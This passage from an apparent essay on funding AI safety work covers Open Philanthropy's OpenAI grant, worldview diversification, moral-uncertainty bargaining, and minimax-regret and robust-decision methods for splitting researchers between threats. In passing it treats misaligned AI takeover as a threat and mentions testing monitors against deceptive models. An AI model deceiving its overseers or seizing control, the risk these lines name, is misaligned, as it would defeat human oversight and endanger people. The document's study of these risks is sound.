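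The grant followed the doctrine closely, including in its tolerance of conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The grant was also a concentrated bet. According to Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

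Hoffman argued that OpenAI was giving up the board seat mainly for the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about safety, since the $30 million was only about 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. In a later comment he added that if the money did matter to OpenAI, it was helping to expand an organisation that he believed increased the risk. Other commenters replied that OpenAI hardly needed the endorsement because it already had famous founders and plenty of talent, and that the $1 billion was only a pledge.

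Later critics also blamed the grant for speeding up AI development. In a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been harmful overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He also said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so critics should not judge it only as a gift to the company.

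The online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* examines what would have happened without the grant. One participant, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway, but would most likely have had to raise money sooner. Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing an impressive model.

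In that example, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26 percent chance of success. If the laboratory already has $100 million, the extra money raises its chance from 63 to 73 percent. If it already has $1 billion, the extra money makes almost no difference. The first participant thought the urn was a poor analogy, because investors will fund a laboratory that shows smaller signs of progress. The size of any acceleration therefore depends on how much of its promised money OpenAI could have used and how easily it could have raised more.

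The benefits are just as hard to measure. The first participant said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Influence through a board can also disappear. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, and three of the four directors who removed him left the board.

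### When a large effect may be harmful

The disagreement about OpenAI shows a problem with looking for the largest possible effect. Suppose a grant has a 10 percent chance of changing the course of AI development by 100 units, for better or worse. If the change has a 60 percent chance of being good, the grant is worth 2 units on average (0.1 × (60 − 40)). If that chance is 45 percent, the grant is worth −1. Doubling the possible effect would double the expected loss in the second case, so a funder who is unsure whether the change would be good gains more from resolving that doubt than from finding a grant with a larger possible effect.

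In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky replied that no philanthropist can avoid unintended effects. He thought funders should study the possible harm until further study adds little, then go ahead if the benefits still look larger. This is reasonable for a grant whose effects a funder can observe and reverse. It is less reassuring when the grant helps build an organisation that the funder can't later control, or when other funders would have declined because they saw the danger, since the most optimistic funder then decides for everyone.

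Most safety research grants carry less of this risk. A small grant to test whether a monitoring method catches deceptive models is unlikely to change the pace of AI development. But research can also have large effects, both good and bad. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models easier to control and also much more useful as products. A funder can make many small research grants without deciding whether each project would be good at its largest scale, as long as someone revisits the question before increasing a small grant to a large one.

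## Dividing money between worldviews

A funder looking for hits has to decide what counts as one. A campaign that frees millions of hens from cages is a huge success to someone who thinks chickens matter morally, and a waste of money to someone who doesn't. The answer depends on the funder's worldview, a set of moral and empirical assumptions that favours one kind of giving and is hard to test. A funder that practises worldview diversification lists the worldviews it finds plausible, assigns each a share of the budget, and spends each share on whatever does the most good by that worldview's standards.

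### How the method developed

In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) compared two kinds of charity. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a person's, 100 times as much if it counts for a hundredth as much, and no good if hens don't matter. Few moral weights make the two charities equally good, so a funder who compares them on one scale will probably give everything to one of them.

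Karnofsky thought these choices involved uncertainty about facts, values and methods (such as how far to trust rough calculations). He proposed putting substantial resources behind every worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible. He thought this suited large funders, but not people who give $100 or even $100,000 a year, nor anyone confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

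In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), Karnofsky began to turn the idea into a budget. He planned to divide the money into buckets, each with its own standard for choosing grants and deciding whether to spend now or save. Open Philanthropy expected the largest allocation to go to its long-termist buckets, which covered risks from advanced AI. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year each on scientific research and policy, mainly for practical reasons such as attracting good advisers.

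The current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, treats scientific progress as a separate worldview. It also gives two arguments against dividing money between worldviews. A funder with perfect information might find that one worldview offered far better opportunities than the others, and should then fund only that one. Philanthropists, unlike investors, also have little reason to hedge.

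| | 2016 | 2018 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldviews | Examples only, such as global poverty, farm animals and catastrophic risks | Long-termist; near-termist and human-centred; near-termist and animal-inclusive | Global health and wellbeing; global catastrophic risk; scientific and technological progress; animal-inclusive |
| Shares | Fund each cause until returns fall sharply or the money would clearly do more elsewhere | Probably at least 50% long-termist and about 10% for "straightforward charity" | No precise formula |
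| Leading argument | Expected value with diminishing returns | Problems with using one scale | Values with no common scale |

### Values with no common scale

Coefficient Giving considers incommensurability the most compelling argument for its method. Two values are incommensurable if there is no shared scale for comparing them. If two worldviews have incommensurable values, a funder can say how much good a grant does according to each worldview, but cannot add the two amounts.

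Averaging over moral views can give opposite answers depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts for a hundredth of a person or for a millionth. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth about 0.005 on average, so one person is worth 200 chickens. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth either 100 or a million, which averages about 500,000. If the funder could help either one person or 1,000 chickens, they should choose the chickens on the first calculation and the person on the second.

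Open Philanthropy described this problem in 2018. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it. The problem doesn't arise for a funder who only wants to prevent deaths and is unsure how many each grant would prevent, because a death counts the same in every forecast.

Open Philanthropy also thought that a funder should take a rare opportunity under one worldview if doing so means giving up only an ordinary amount of good under another. In its example, cage-free campaigns do the equivalent of 5 human life-years of good per dollar, the usual health charities do 0.002, and a newly discovered treatment for a rare disease would do 2. The treatment is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant but less than half as good as the campaigns. A funder using one scale would therefore reject it, though many people would want to fund it anyway.

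Even if the goods that two worldviews recommend are incommensurable, meaning that nobody can compare them, it doesn't follow that splitting money between the worldviews is better than giving it all to one. The funder needs a further reason to split, such as fairness between the views, and that reason must also determine each view's share. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that incommensurability is a controversial position in philosophy, and accepts that its method will not maximise impact by any single standard.

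### Diminishing returns and the veil of ignorance

Even with a common scale, a large funder may do more good by spreading its money. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much at the relevant scale. He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the rest. If an ordinary worldview yields 1 unit of good from a tenth of the budget, the best one yields 5 from a tenth and 10 from all of it. Splitting the budget evenly yields 14, with 5 from the best worldview and 1 from each of the other nine.

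If tenfold spending always doubles the good, equalizing marginal returns gives the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53 percent of the budget, and raises the total to 15.7 units. An even split is better than concentration only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others. In the hen example, the gap can be 100-fold or 10,000-fold, so diminishing returns justify an even split only for a funder who already thinks the worldviews are roughly comparable. Karnofsky did think so, though he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally.

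His next argument treats worldviews as the values of different people. Suppose ten people with different values know that one of them will become very rich, but not which one. Behind this veil of ignorance, they can agree that the rich person will support everyone's causes. With the same returns as before, the rich person could spend all the money on their own cause and produce 2 units by their own standards, or share it and produce 1 unit for each of the ten people. Each person therefore expects 1 unit with the agreement and 0.2 units (a tenth of 2) without it.

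This argument also depends on diminishing returns. If returns were linear, each person would expect 1 unit either way and would have no reason to agree unless they disliked risk. Another weakness is that the agreement is imaginary, since no foundation with other values has promised to support Open Philanthropy's causes in return. A real agreement among strangers would also include people whose values the funder rejects, but Karnofsky applied the argument only to worldviews he found appealing. The veil of ignorance is a good reason for a funder to be generous towards views it takes seriously, but a funder can't use it to decide which views to take seriously.

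### Practical gains

Working under several worldviews has practical benefits too. A funder keeps the option of expanding its work on a cause if its beliefs change, and can apply lessons from causes with quick results to causes with slow ones. Its advice is useful to more donors, and Karnofsky expected varied work to help with recruitment and morale.

Karnofsky also thought diversification would make it easier to judge a funder's record. A funder who backs one long shot will probably see no major success even if the choice was sound, while a funder who backs ten can reasonably hope for at least one. He admitted that this benefit was limited, because the same people would choose all ten causes by similar reasoning.

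These gains are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly the funder's own experience. They are also a stronger reason to keep a minimum presence in each area than to give each area a large share. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, supported by one to three colleagues who knew it well, but rapidly diminishing returns from adding more staff.

### Setting the shares

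The simplest rule is to divide the money in proportion to credence, so that someone with 60 percent credence in a moral theory spends 60 percent of their resources as that theory recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this rule Proportionality. They find it attractive for a donor named Jane, who is unsure whether morality requires her to fund deworming pills for distant children or local soup kitchens.

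Proportionality works badly when grants interfere with one another. Suppose Jane thinks creating more people is equally likely to be good or bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets are a good second choice under both moral views, so Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should spend everything on nets. They propose imagining a representative for each moral view and asking what the representatives would agree to.

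A moral parliament is an older version of this idea. Bostrom (2009) offered it as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate before voting. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know this in advance. They vote as if a lottery would decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise with a minority whose option could win.

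Newberry and Ord's example is a diner, Kira, who can order pork, clams or lentils. She has 40 percent credence in a view that counts only human welfare and favours pork, and the rest in three views that forbid it. She would eat pork if she followed her most credible theory. If she chose the option most likely to be permissible, she would eat clams, because views with 50 percent of her credence allow them. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentils, because no delegate strongly objects to them.

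Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the debate with a formula. For two theories, the best option makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values according to each theory, p₁ and p₂ are the credences, and d₁ and d₂ are the values if the theories' representatives fail to agree. Suppose three options have values (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and d₁ and d₂ are both 0. The formula then selects the middle option at any credence in the first theory from 30 to 70 percent.

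The main rival method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies an option's value under each theory by the credence in that theory and adds the results. It agrees with the formula here if both theories use the same scale. But if one unit on the second theory's scale is worth 100 units on the first's, it selects the second theory's top-ranked option even at 95 percent credence in the first. The bargaining result doesn't change, because multiplying all of one theory's values by 100 leaves the ranking of the products the same.

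Bargaining over a budget often produces the same split as Proportionality. If each representative values only the money that goes to their own causes, and returns are linear for both, credences of 60 and 40 percent divide $100 million into $60 million and $40 million. But the split also depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if they don't agree. If existing commitments would send $30 million to the second worldview and leave the rest unspent, the formula gives the second $58 million and the first $42 million. Someone has to choose the disagreement point, and no theory of bargaining determines the right choice when the bargainers are imaginary.

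In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of its rival, but in the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* they call it an open question which is better. Open Philanthropy planned to combine several considerations and let staff compare their own estimates. It would start from credences but give more to worldviews with more at stake. Suppose a funder has 80 percent credence in one worldview and 20 percent in another whose opportunities are 1,000 times as good. Splitting the money strictly by credence would still give the second worldview only 20 percent, while a strict expected-value calculation would give it nearly everything. Open Philanthropy expected to end up somewhere between the two.

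### Shifting exchange rates

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects that fixed annual shares waste money even by the standards of the worldviews that receive it. Suppose worldviews A and B measure good in different units. The last $1,000 in the budget would buy either 10 A-units or 100 B-units in year 1, and either 20 A-units or 50 B-units in year 2. A funder who gives each worldview $1,000 in both years therefore implicitly values one A-unit at 10 B-units in the first year and 2.5 in the second, although its values have not changed.

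| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | $1,000 each: 10 A, 100 B | $1,000 each: 20 A, 50 B | 30 A, 150 B |
| After a swap | $2,000 to B: 200 B | $2,000 to A: 40 A | 40 A, 200 B |

If A's $1,000 moves to year 2 and B's moves to year 1, the funder gains 10 A-units and 50 B-units with the same budget. Someone who thinks the two units can't be compared can reject exchange rates between them, but still has to accept that the swap is an improvement, because it is better by both standards. Newberry and Ord concede a similar problem for moral parliaments. A parliament that makes decisions one at a time may choose a series of options that every delegate thinks is worse than another series. It could avoid this by deciding everything at once, but that would be impossibly complex.

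Trading and saving can recover much of the loss. The manager of A's bucket could save $1,000 for year 2, and B's manager could borrow it in year 1 and repay it later. A foundation with a large endowment could set shares for a decade and let each manager choose when to spend. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already allowed buckets to save and considered deals between them, so Sempere's objection applies more strongly to the simple version named in the title than to what the funder intended.

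The managers also have to predict next year's opportunities. Suppose $1,000 in year 2 might instead buy only 5 A-units or 200 B-units. On average, the swap helps A if the original forecast has more than a 1 in 3 chance of being right, but helps B only if that chance is above 2 in 3. Frequent swaps would also disrupt the stable budgets that Open Philanthropy found useful for specialist staff.

Sempere regards trading as a makeshift fix. The terms would depend on arbitrary facts such as who negotiates best, so he would prefer that a funder estimate the relative value of its causes directly. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. But he calls current estimates for speculative long-term causes very rudimentary, and research can't supply a common scale if the values don't have one. Saving across years is a cheaper fix and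 doesn't require a common scale.

### Whether the method suits threat models

A funder could treat threat models as worldviews, with one budget for misaligned takeover, another for misuse and a third for concentration of power. The argument from incommensurable values gives little support to this plan, because people who disagree about takeover and misuse usually want to prevent the same things, such as mass death. They differ over what is likely and what would help, which fits the pattern in *Why They Disagree*. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that empirical uncertainty usually comes with a shared scale, as when a gambler measures every outcome in dollars. With such a scale, a funder can average over forecasts.

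Dividing money by credence also makes less sense for threats than for worldviews. Worldviews at least partly exclude one another, so credences in them can add up to 100 percent. Takeover and misuse could both happen, or neither, so chances of 10 and 4 percent don't directly translate into shares of funding. Scaling them up to 71 and 29 percent would ignore how much each researcher could achieve. If work on misuse were five times as effective per person, the best split under logarithmic returns would give misuse about two-thirds of the researchers (4 × 5 against 10 × 1).

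Diminishing returns and the practical gains remain good arguments for covering several threat models, and disagreement about method is another. Open Philanthropy noted that some people reject long-termist giving because they distrust speculative calculations, and that assessing their worry with another such calculation begs the question. The same can happen within AI safety, where some researchers trust theoretical arguments about systems that don't yet exist, while others trust only experiments on current models. A funder who assigns the theory a 10 percent chance and multiplies it by billions of lives has already accepted the theorists' method. Separate budgets for the two kinds of work would avoid this, although the funder would still have to choose their sizes.

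People who share values but make different forecasts can also trade. Suppose one group thinks money has a 50 percent chance of being useless after 2030, because dangerous AI will have arrived, and another puts that chance at 10 percent. Apart from that risk, a dollar is equally useful to both groups at either time. If the second group lends the first $1 million now in return for $1.5 million after 2030, the first expects to give up $0.75 million of useful money and the second expects to receive $1.35 million, so both gain by their own forecasts. But the second group must be able to collect the repayment, which is easier inside one foundation than between separate donors.

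### Where values enter

Values affect funding choices more when threats differ in kind. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 800 million people and a 0.5 percent chance of human extinction, which would kill 8 billion. The expected deaths are 80 million from the pandemic and 40 million from extinction, so someone who counts only people alive today should worry more about the pandemic, while someone who also counts all future generations should worry far more about extinction. In 2018 Karnofsky thought there was easily a 10 percent chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives implies. A permanent dictatorship is also hard to weigh against extinction, because people disagree about how bad life without freedom would be.

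The hardest comparison involves the suffering of digital minds. If some future AI systems can have experiences, developers might create them in enormous numbers and treat them badly. As with hens, someone who gives these systems no moral weight will see no value in protecting them, while someone who counts each of them as a person may think their suffering outweighs every other risk from AI. Part of the disagreement is factual, but research may not settle it soon. After a long study of which animals matter morally, Open Philanthropy's researcher was still unwilling to publish even rough guesses of their relative weights.

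The two concerns can also conflict. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that someone might devote all their effort to preventing a vast future full of suffering, though it considered this a much narrower target than reducing the risk of extinction. A person with that aim could oppose work that only makes human survival more likely, since survival makes such a future possible. If a funder gave half its money to each side, some of the effects might cancel out, as they did for Jane. Both sides could instead support research on how to tell whether an AI system is suffering, or on rules for how companies should treat one that might be.

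A funder who takes both concerns seriously therefore has good reason to give work on digital minds its own budget and standard of success. Work on takeover and work on misuse can compete for the same money if the people dividing it agree on what they are trying to prevent.

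## Regret and robustness as alternatives to expected value

People who agree on what they want to prevent may still disagree about how likely each threat is, and a funder may be unable to defend any single probability to all of them. Calculating an expected value requires a specific probability for each threat, so decision theorists have developed other rules that need only a range of probabilities, or none.

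Suppose a funder has 90 researchers and exactly one of two threats is real, but nobody knows which. Putting all 90 on the real threat would remove 12 percentage points of risk if that threat is misaligned takeover, or 6 if it is misuse. Work on the wrong threat achieves nothing, and returns are linear. To maximise expected value, the funder should put everyone on takeover if the probability that it is the real threat is above 1 in 3, and everyone on misuse if it is below. If informed people's estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, the funder can't tell which allocation is right.

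### Four rules applied to one choice

Decision theorists call each possible situation a state. Under maximin, the funder chooses the option whose worst result across the states is best. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares options by their regret, which is how far an option's result falls short of the best achievable result in the same state. If all 90 people work on takeover and misuse turns out to be the real threat, the regret is 6 points, because the best choice would have removed 6 and this one removed none. The funder chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

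The other two rules need more input from the funder. Under maximin over a set of probabilities, the funder calculates each option's expected value for every probability that seems reasonable, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Under satisficing, the funder sets a standard and accepts any option that meets it.

| On takeover / on misuse | Points removed if takeover is real | Points removed if misuse is real | Largest regret | Lowest expected value if takeover has a 40–70% chance |
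|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 60 / 30 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 30 / 60 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 0 / 90 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 1.8 |

Maximin favours the 30/60 split, which removes 4 points in either state. It puts most people on misuse because research achieves less there, so it takes more people to raise the worst result. Minimax regret favours the 60/30 split, which puts most people on takeover because neglecting it would forgo a larger reduction. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they usually lead to different choices.

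With a range of 40 to 70 percent, maximin over a set of probabilities assigns all 90 researchers to takeover. If the funder lowers the bottom of the range to 30 percent, the best choice becomes the 30/60 split. The rule lets a funder use evidence without settling on one probability, but in this example a small change to the range moves two-thirds of the researchers.

Satisficing depends just as much on the standard. If the funder wants to remove at least 2 points whichever state holds, both mixed options are acceptable, and the funder can choose between them on other grounds, such as which requires fewer people to change fields. If the standard is 5 points, no option meets it in both states.

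### Why minimax regret divides the researchers

When returns are linear, expected value gives no reason to split researchers between threats, but minimax regret does. Suppose that, with every researcher working on it, agenda A removes *a* points if its threat is real, and agenda B removes *b* points if the other threat is real. Let *x* be the share of researchers on A. If A's threat is real, the funder removes *ax* points rather than *a*, so the regret is *a*(1 − *x*). If B's threat is real, the regret is *bx*.

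Moving people to A lowers one of these regrets and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

a(1 − x) = bx, which gives x = a/(a + b)

When a is 12 and b is 6, A gets two-thirds of the researchers, and the largest regret is ab/(a + b), or 4 points. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same formula for a general choice between two actions. It also shows that if the decision-maker can't split, the largest regret is at least the smaller of a and b, which is 6 points here.

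A similar formula applies when a funder knows how good one agenda is but can only set limits for the other. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, derives the share for the newer option:

(best case for the new option − value of the known one) / (best case − worst case for the new option)

If a known agenda would remove 6 points and an untried one might remove anything from 0 to 10, minimax regret would assign 40 percent of the researchers to the untried agenda. Maximin would assign it none, because its worst case of 0 is below the known agenda's 6.

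Manski illustrates the appeal of splitting with an imaginary disease called x-pox, which kills everyone who doesn't get effective treatment. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, in which case everyone lives or everyone dies, or give each treatment to half the population and be certain that half will survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice.

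A safety funder who splits researchers between two threats can't get the same guarantee of saving half of humanity, because a takeover or an extinction-level pandemic would affect everyone. Splitting them only lowers the probability of catastrophe by some amount in each state of the world. Under minimax regret, the funder doesn't have to say how likely each threat is, but still has to estimate how much research would lower that probability.

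### The price of robustness

Suppose a and b are both 10 points and the first threat has a 60 percent chance of being the real one. Putting everyone on it has an expected value of 6 points (0.6 × 10) and a largest regret of 10. Splitting them evenly has an expected value of 5 and a largest regret of 5. A funder who chooses the even split for robustness gives up 1 point of expected value to halve the largest regret.

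The even split gives up more expected value as the evidence becomes stronger. It loses half a point at a 55 percent chance and 4 points at 90 percent, where concentrating is worth 9 and the even split is still worth 5. Minimax regret is therefore most attractive when the evidence barely favours one threat.

Diminishing returns also reduce the expected value a funder gives up by splitting researchers evenly. If returns follow the square-root curve, the even split removes about 7.07 points in either state. The division with the highest expected value puts about 69 percent of the researchers on the likelier threat and removes 7.21 points on average. The even split therefore gives up only 0.14 points, compared with 1 point without diminishing returns. A funder who already spreads researchers because of diminishing returns loses little by spreading them slightly more evenly.

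Increasing returns can remove the case for splitting. If each agenda achieves nothing until more than half the researchers join it, an even split removes no risk in either state, and its largest regret is 10, the same as for concentrating. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, concludes that minimax regret always leads to a mixed allocation, except where there are large fixed costs. An agenda with a high critical mass has such costs.

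### Adjusting the shares as results arrive

In Manski's adaptive diversification, a planner recalculates the minimax-regret share each time new results narrow the range of possible outcomes. His example is a summer programme that prepares pupils for American high school. The planner knows from experience that without the programme, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades on time. Nobody has tried the programme, so the average with it could be anything from 0 to 4.

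| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new pupils who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 grades | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

After the first year, 90 percent of the pupils in the programme have completed a grade, so the final average can't be below 0.9 or above 3.9. The share rises as these limits narrow toward a figure above 2.7.

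In a bandit problem, regret usually means the total reward lost while learning, and a funder who explores may accept a worse result now to learn something for later. Manski's planner never does this. The planner divides each year's pupils in the way that is best by the minimax-regret standard, and the information is a by-product. The planner doesn't need to know how many decisions are left, but also won't explore more when there are many.

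Manski's main practical application is drug approval. American regulators normally approve or reject a new drug after trials that give it to two or three thousand people, and these trials often measure stand-ins such as cholesterol rather than heart attacks. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) proposed that regulators allow limited sales while longer trials continue, raise the limit as evidence accumulates and make a final decision later.

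A safety funder could adjust an agenda's share in the same way, but good results may hardly raise the worst case. A pupil who has completed a grade can't lose it, so every good result raises the worst case, whereas a safety method that works on today's models may still fail completely on a more capable one. In the example of the untried agenda, a good test result might leave the worst case at 0 and the share at 40 percent, while a bad result that lowered the best case from 10 to 8 points would cut the share to 25 percent. A funder who applied the rule strictly could therefore end up reducing an agenda's share after failures but never raising it after successes.

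### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for planning under deep uncertainty. Lempert explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that analysts use computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. They simulate a strategy in many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, then redesign it and test it again.

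A robust strategy performs fairly well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), analysts often measure performance by regret, but they look for small regret across many futures rather than trying to minimize the maximum regret. The method's developers give no rule for what counts as small, so users have to set the standard.

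The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. They combined climate projections, records of past flows, demand forecasts and dam operating rules into 23,508 possible futures, and simulated the river to 2060 in each. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a large reservoir, above 1,000 feet. The existing management plan could fail to do this if the river's long-term average flow dropped below 15 million acre-feet a year and its average flow during an eight-year drought dropped below 13 million.

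The planners then compared four sets of measures, including water conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One set emphasised reliable supply and another emphasised the environment. A third contained only the measures common to both, which were therefore good candidates for early action. Each year in the simulations, a manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next measure on the list only if these fell below set limits.

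Safety funders have no simulation comparable to a river model, but they can use a simpler version of the method. They could write down the assumptions behind their budget, look for a plausible future in which the budget would fail, and decide in advance which signs would lead them to change it. For example, a funder might plan to expand research on models' internal computations if developers begin training systems whose written reasoning people can't read. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* argues for more detailed modelling of this kind because most AI scenarios so far have been illustrative rather than comprehensive.

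Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the method may rely on hidden probabilities. An analyst who prefers the strategy that succeeds in the most futures is in effect treating those futures as equally likely. Suppose the funder with 90 researchers wants to remove at least 5 points and lists one takeover future and one misuse future. Putting everyone on takeover succeeds in the first, and putting everyone on misuse succeeds in the second. If the funder divides the misuse future into biological attacks, cyberattacks and disinformation, with the same results in each, putting everyone on misuse succeeds in three futures out of four. That strategy now looks more robust, although the funder has learned nothing new.

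### Minimax regret for safety compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to how one AI company divides its computing power. At the start, 50 percent goes to research that makes models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Gan models the period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. He assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the company keeps this split.

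A regulator wants more safety research but doesn't know how it works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether the danger continues after the 18 months, and whether safety research also advances capability. The regulator has to choose fixed shares before learning which possibility is true. The shares must keep customers' losses within a set limit and delay progress by no more than 12 months. Regret is the probability of catastrophe under the chosen shares minus the probability under the best fixed shares for the possibility that is true.

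The results depend on whether customers can immediately use the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period. The last column gives the worst regret if capability research must keep its full 50 percent, so all the extra safety computing is taken from customers.

| Freed computing goes to customers at once? | Limit on customers' losses | Capability / safety / customers (%) | Worst regret (points) | Worst regret if only customers pay (points) |
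|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11.5% | 50 / 14.5 / 35.5 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Yes | 34.5% | 49.5 / 30.5 / 20 | 6.52 | 6.69 |
| Yes | 69.1% | 36.5 / 41.5 / 22 | 7.78 | 10.65 |
| No | 11.5% | 41 / 14 / 45 | 4.86 | 8.92 |
| No | 34.5% | 29.5 / 27 / 43.5 | 7.37 | 13.37 |
| No | 69.1% | 21.5 / 41 / 37.5 | 8.36 | 23.58 |

Nearly all of the regret comes from the three possibilities in which safety research also advances capability. In the other ten, the regulator's chosen shares are at most 0.28 points worse than the best fixed shares, because roughly the same shares are best whether or not safety research is productive.

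When safety research also advances capability, moving computing power to it delays progress less and customers lose less. A regulator who knew this would support more safety research. In the first row of the table, learning whether this effect exists would cut the worst-case regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The effect is realistic, since reinforcement learning from human feedback improved both safety and usefulness.

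A funding split can have low regret and still carry a high risk. With the shares in the first row, the probability of catastrophe is 58 percent under Gan's standard assumptions and above 99 percent in the worst of the 13 possibilities, but no other fixed shares would have done much better. Gan acknowledges that the numbers come from a single scenario with assumed levels of danger.

The study also concerns computing power rather than people or threat models. Its main result would not apply to the earlier choice between takeover and misuse, because the best division there changes completely from one state to the other.

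### Objections to minimax regret

When a funder picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, adding a third option can reverse the choice between the first two, even if the funder rejects the third. Suppose the only options are the 60/30 split, which removes 8 points if takeover is real and 2 if misuse is, and the 30/60 split, which removes 4 in either state. Their largest regrets are 2 and 4 points, so the funder chooses 60/30. Now add a new programme that would remove 11 points if misuse is real and none if takeover is. The largest regrets become 9 points for 60/30, 7 for 30/60 and 8 for the new programme, so the funder switches to 30/60.

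| Option | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three options |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 | 2 | 9 |
| 30 / 60 | 4 | 7 |
| New programme | – | 8 |

The funder now chooses 30/60, although neither of the original options has changed. A defender of minimax regret could reply that the new programme shows how much the funder might lose by neglecting misuse. But the funder isn't going to support that programme, so its existence seems a poor reason to move 30 people. The reversal also gives advocates an incentive to propose ambitious plans that nobody will carry out.

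The result also depends on which states the funder lists. Listing the same state several times doesn't change it, though it does change the count of successful futures. Adding a single extreme state, however, can determine the decision. Suppose someone describes a version of takeover in which the 90 researchers would remove 100 points rather than 12. The takeover agenda's share rises from two-thirds to 100/106, or about 94 percent, even if the new state has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A funder could leave out very unlikely states, but would then need to judge which are too unlikely to count. Manski notes that decision theory covers only the possibilities that people have thought to list.

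More generally, strict minimax regret ignores evidence about likelihood. The 60/30 split is the same whether most experts think takeover is the real threat or almost none do. This is a serious weakness, because even weak evidence should matter when people's lives depend on the decision.

A funder can partly correct this problem by calculating regret in expected value over a range of probabilities. If takeover could have any probability from 0 to 100 percent, the funder should still put 60 of the 90 people on it. If the range is 20 to 70 percent, 66 should work on takeover. If it is 40 to 70 percent, all 90 should, because that choice has the highest expected value at every probability in the range. Disagreement about the probability therefore justifies a split only if it is wide enough to change which agenda has the highest expected value.

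This version is easier to defend than strict minimax regret, but adding an option can still reverse the funder's choice, and the funder still has to choose the range. It is most useful as a second calculation alongside expected value. If a small move away from the best estimate greatly reduces the largest regret, the funder has a good reason to make it.

### Whether altruists should try to be sure of making a difference

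Some donors split their gifts because they don't want to discover that everything they gave was wasted. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion. It is about the effect of a person's own actions, whereas ordinary risk aversion is about how well things turn out overall. The two can support opposite choices.

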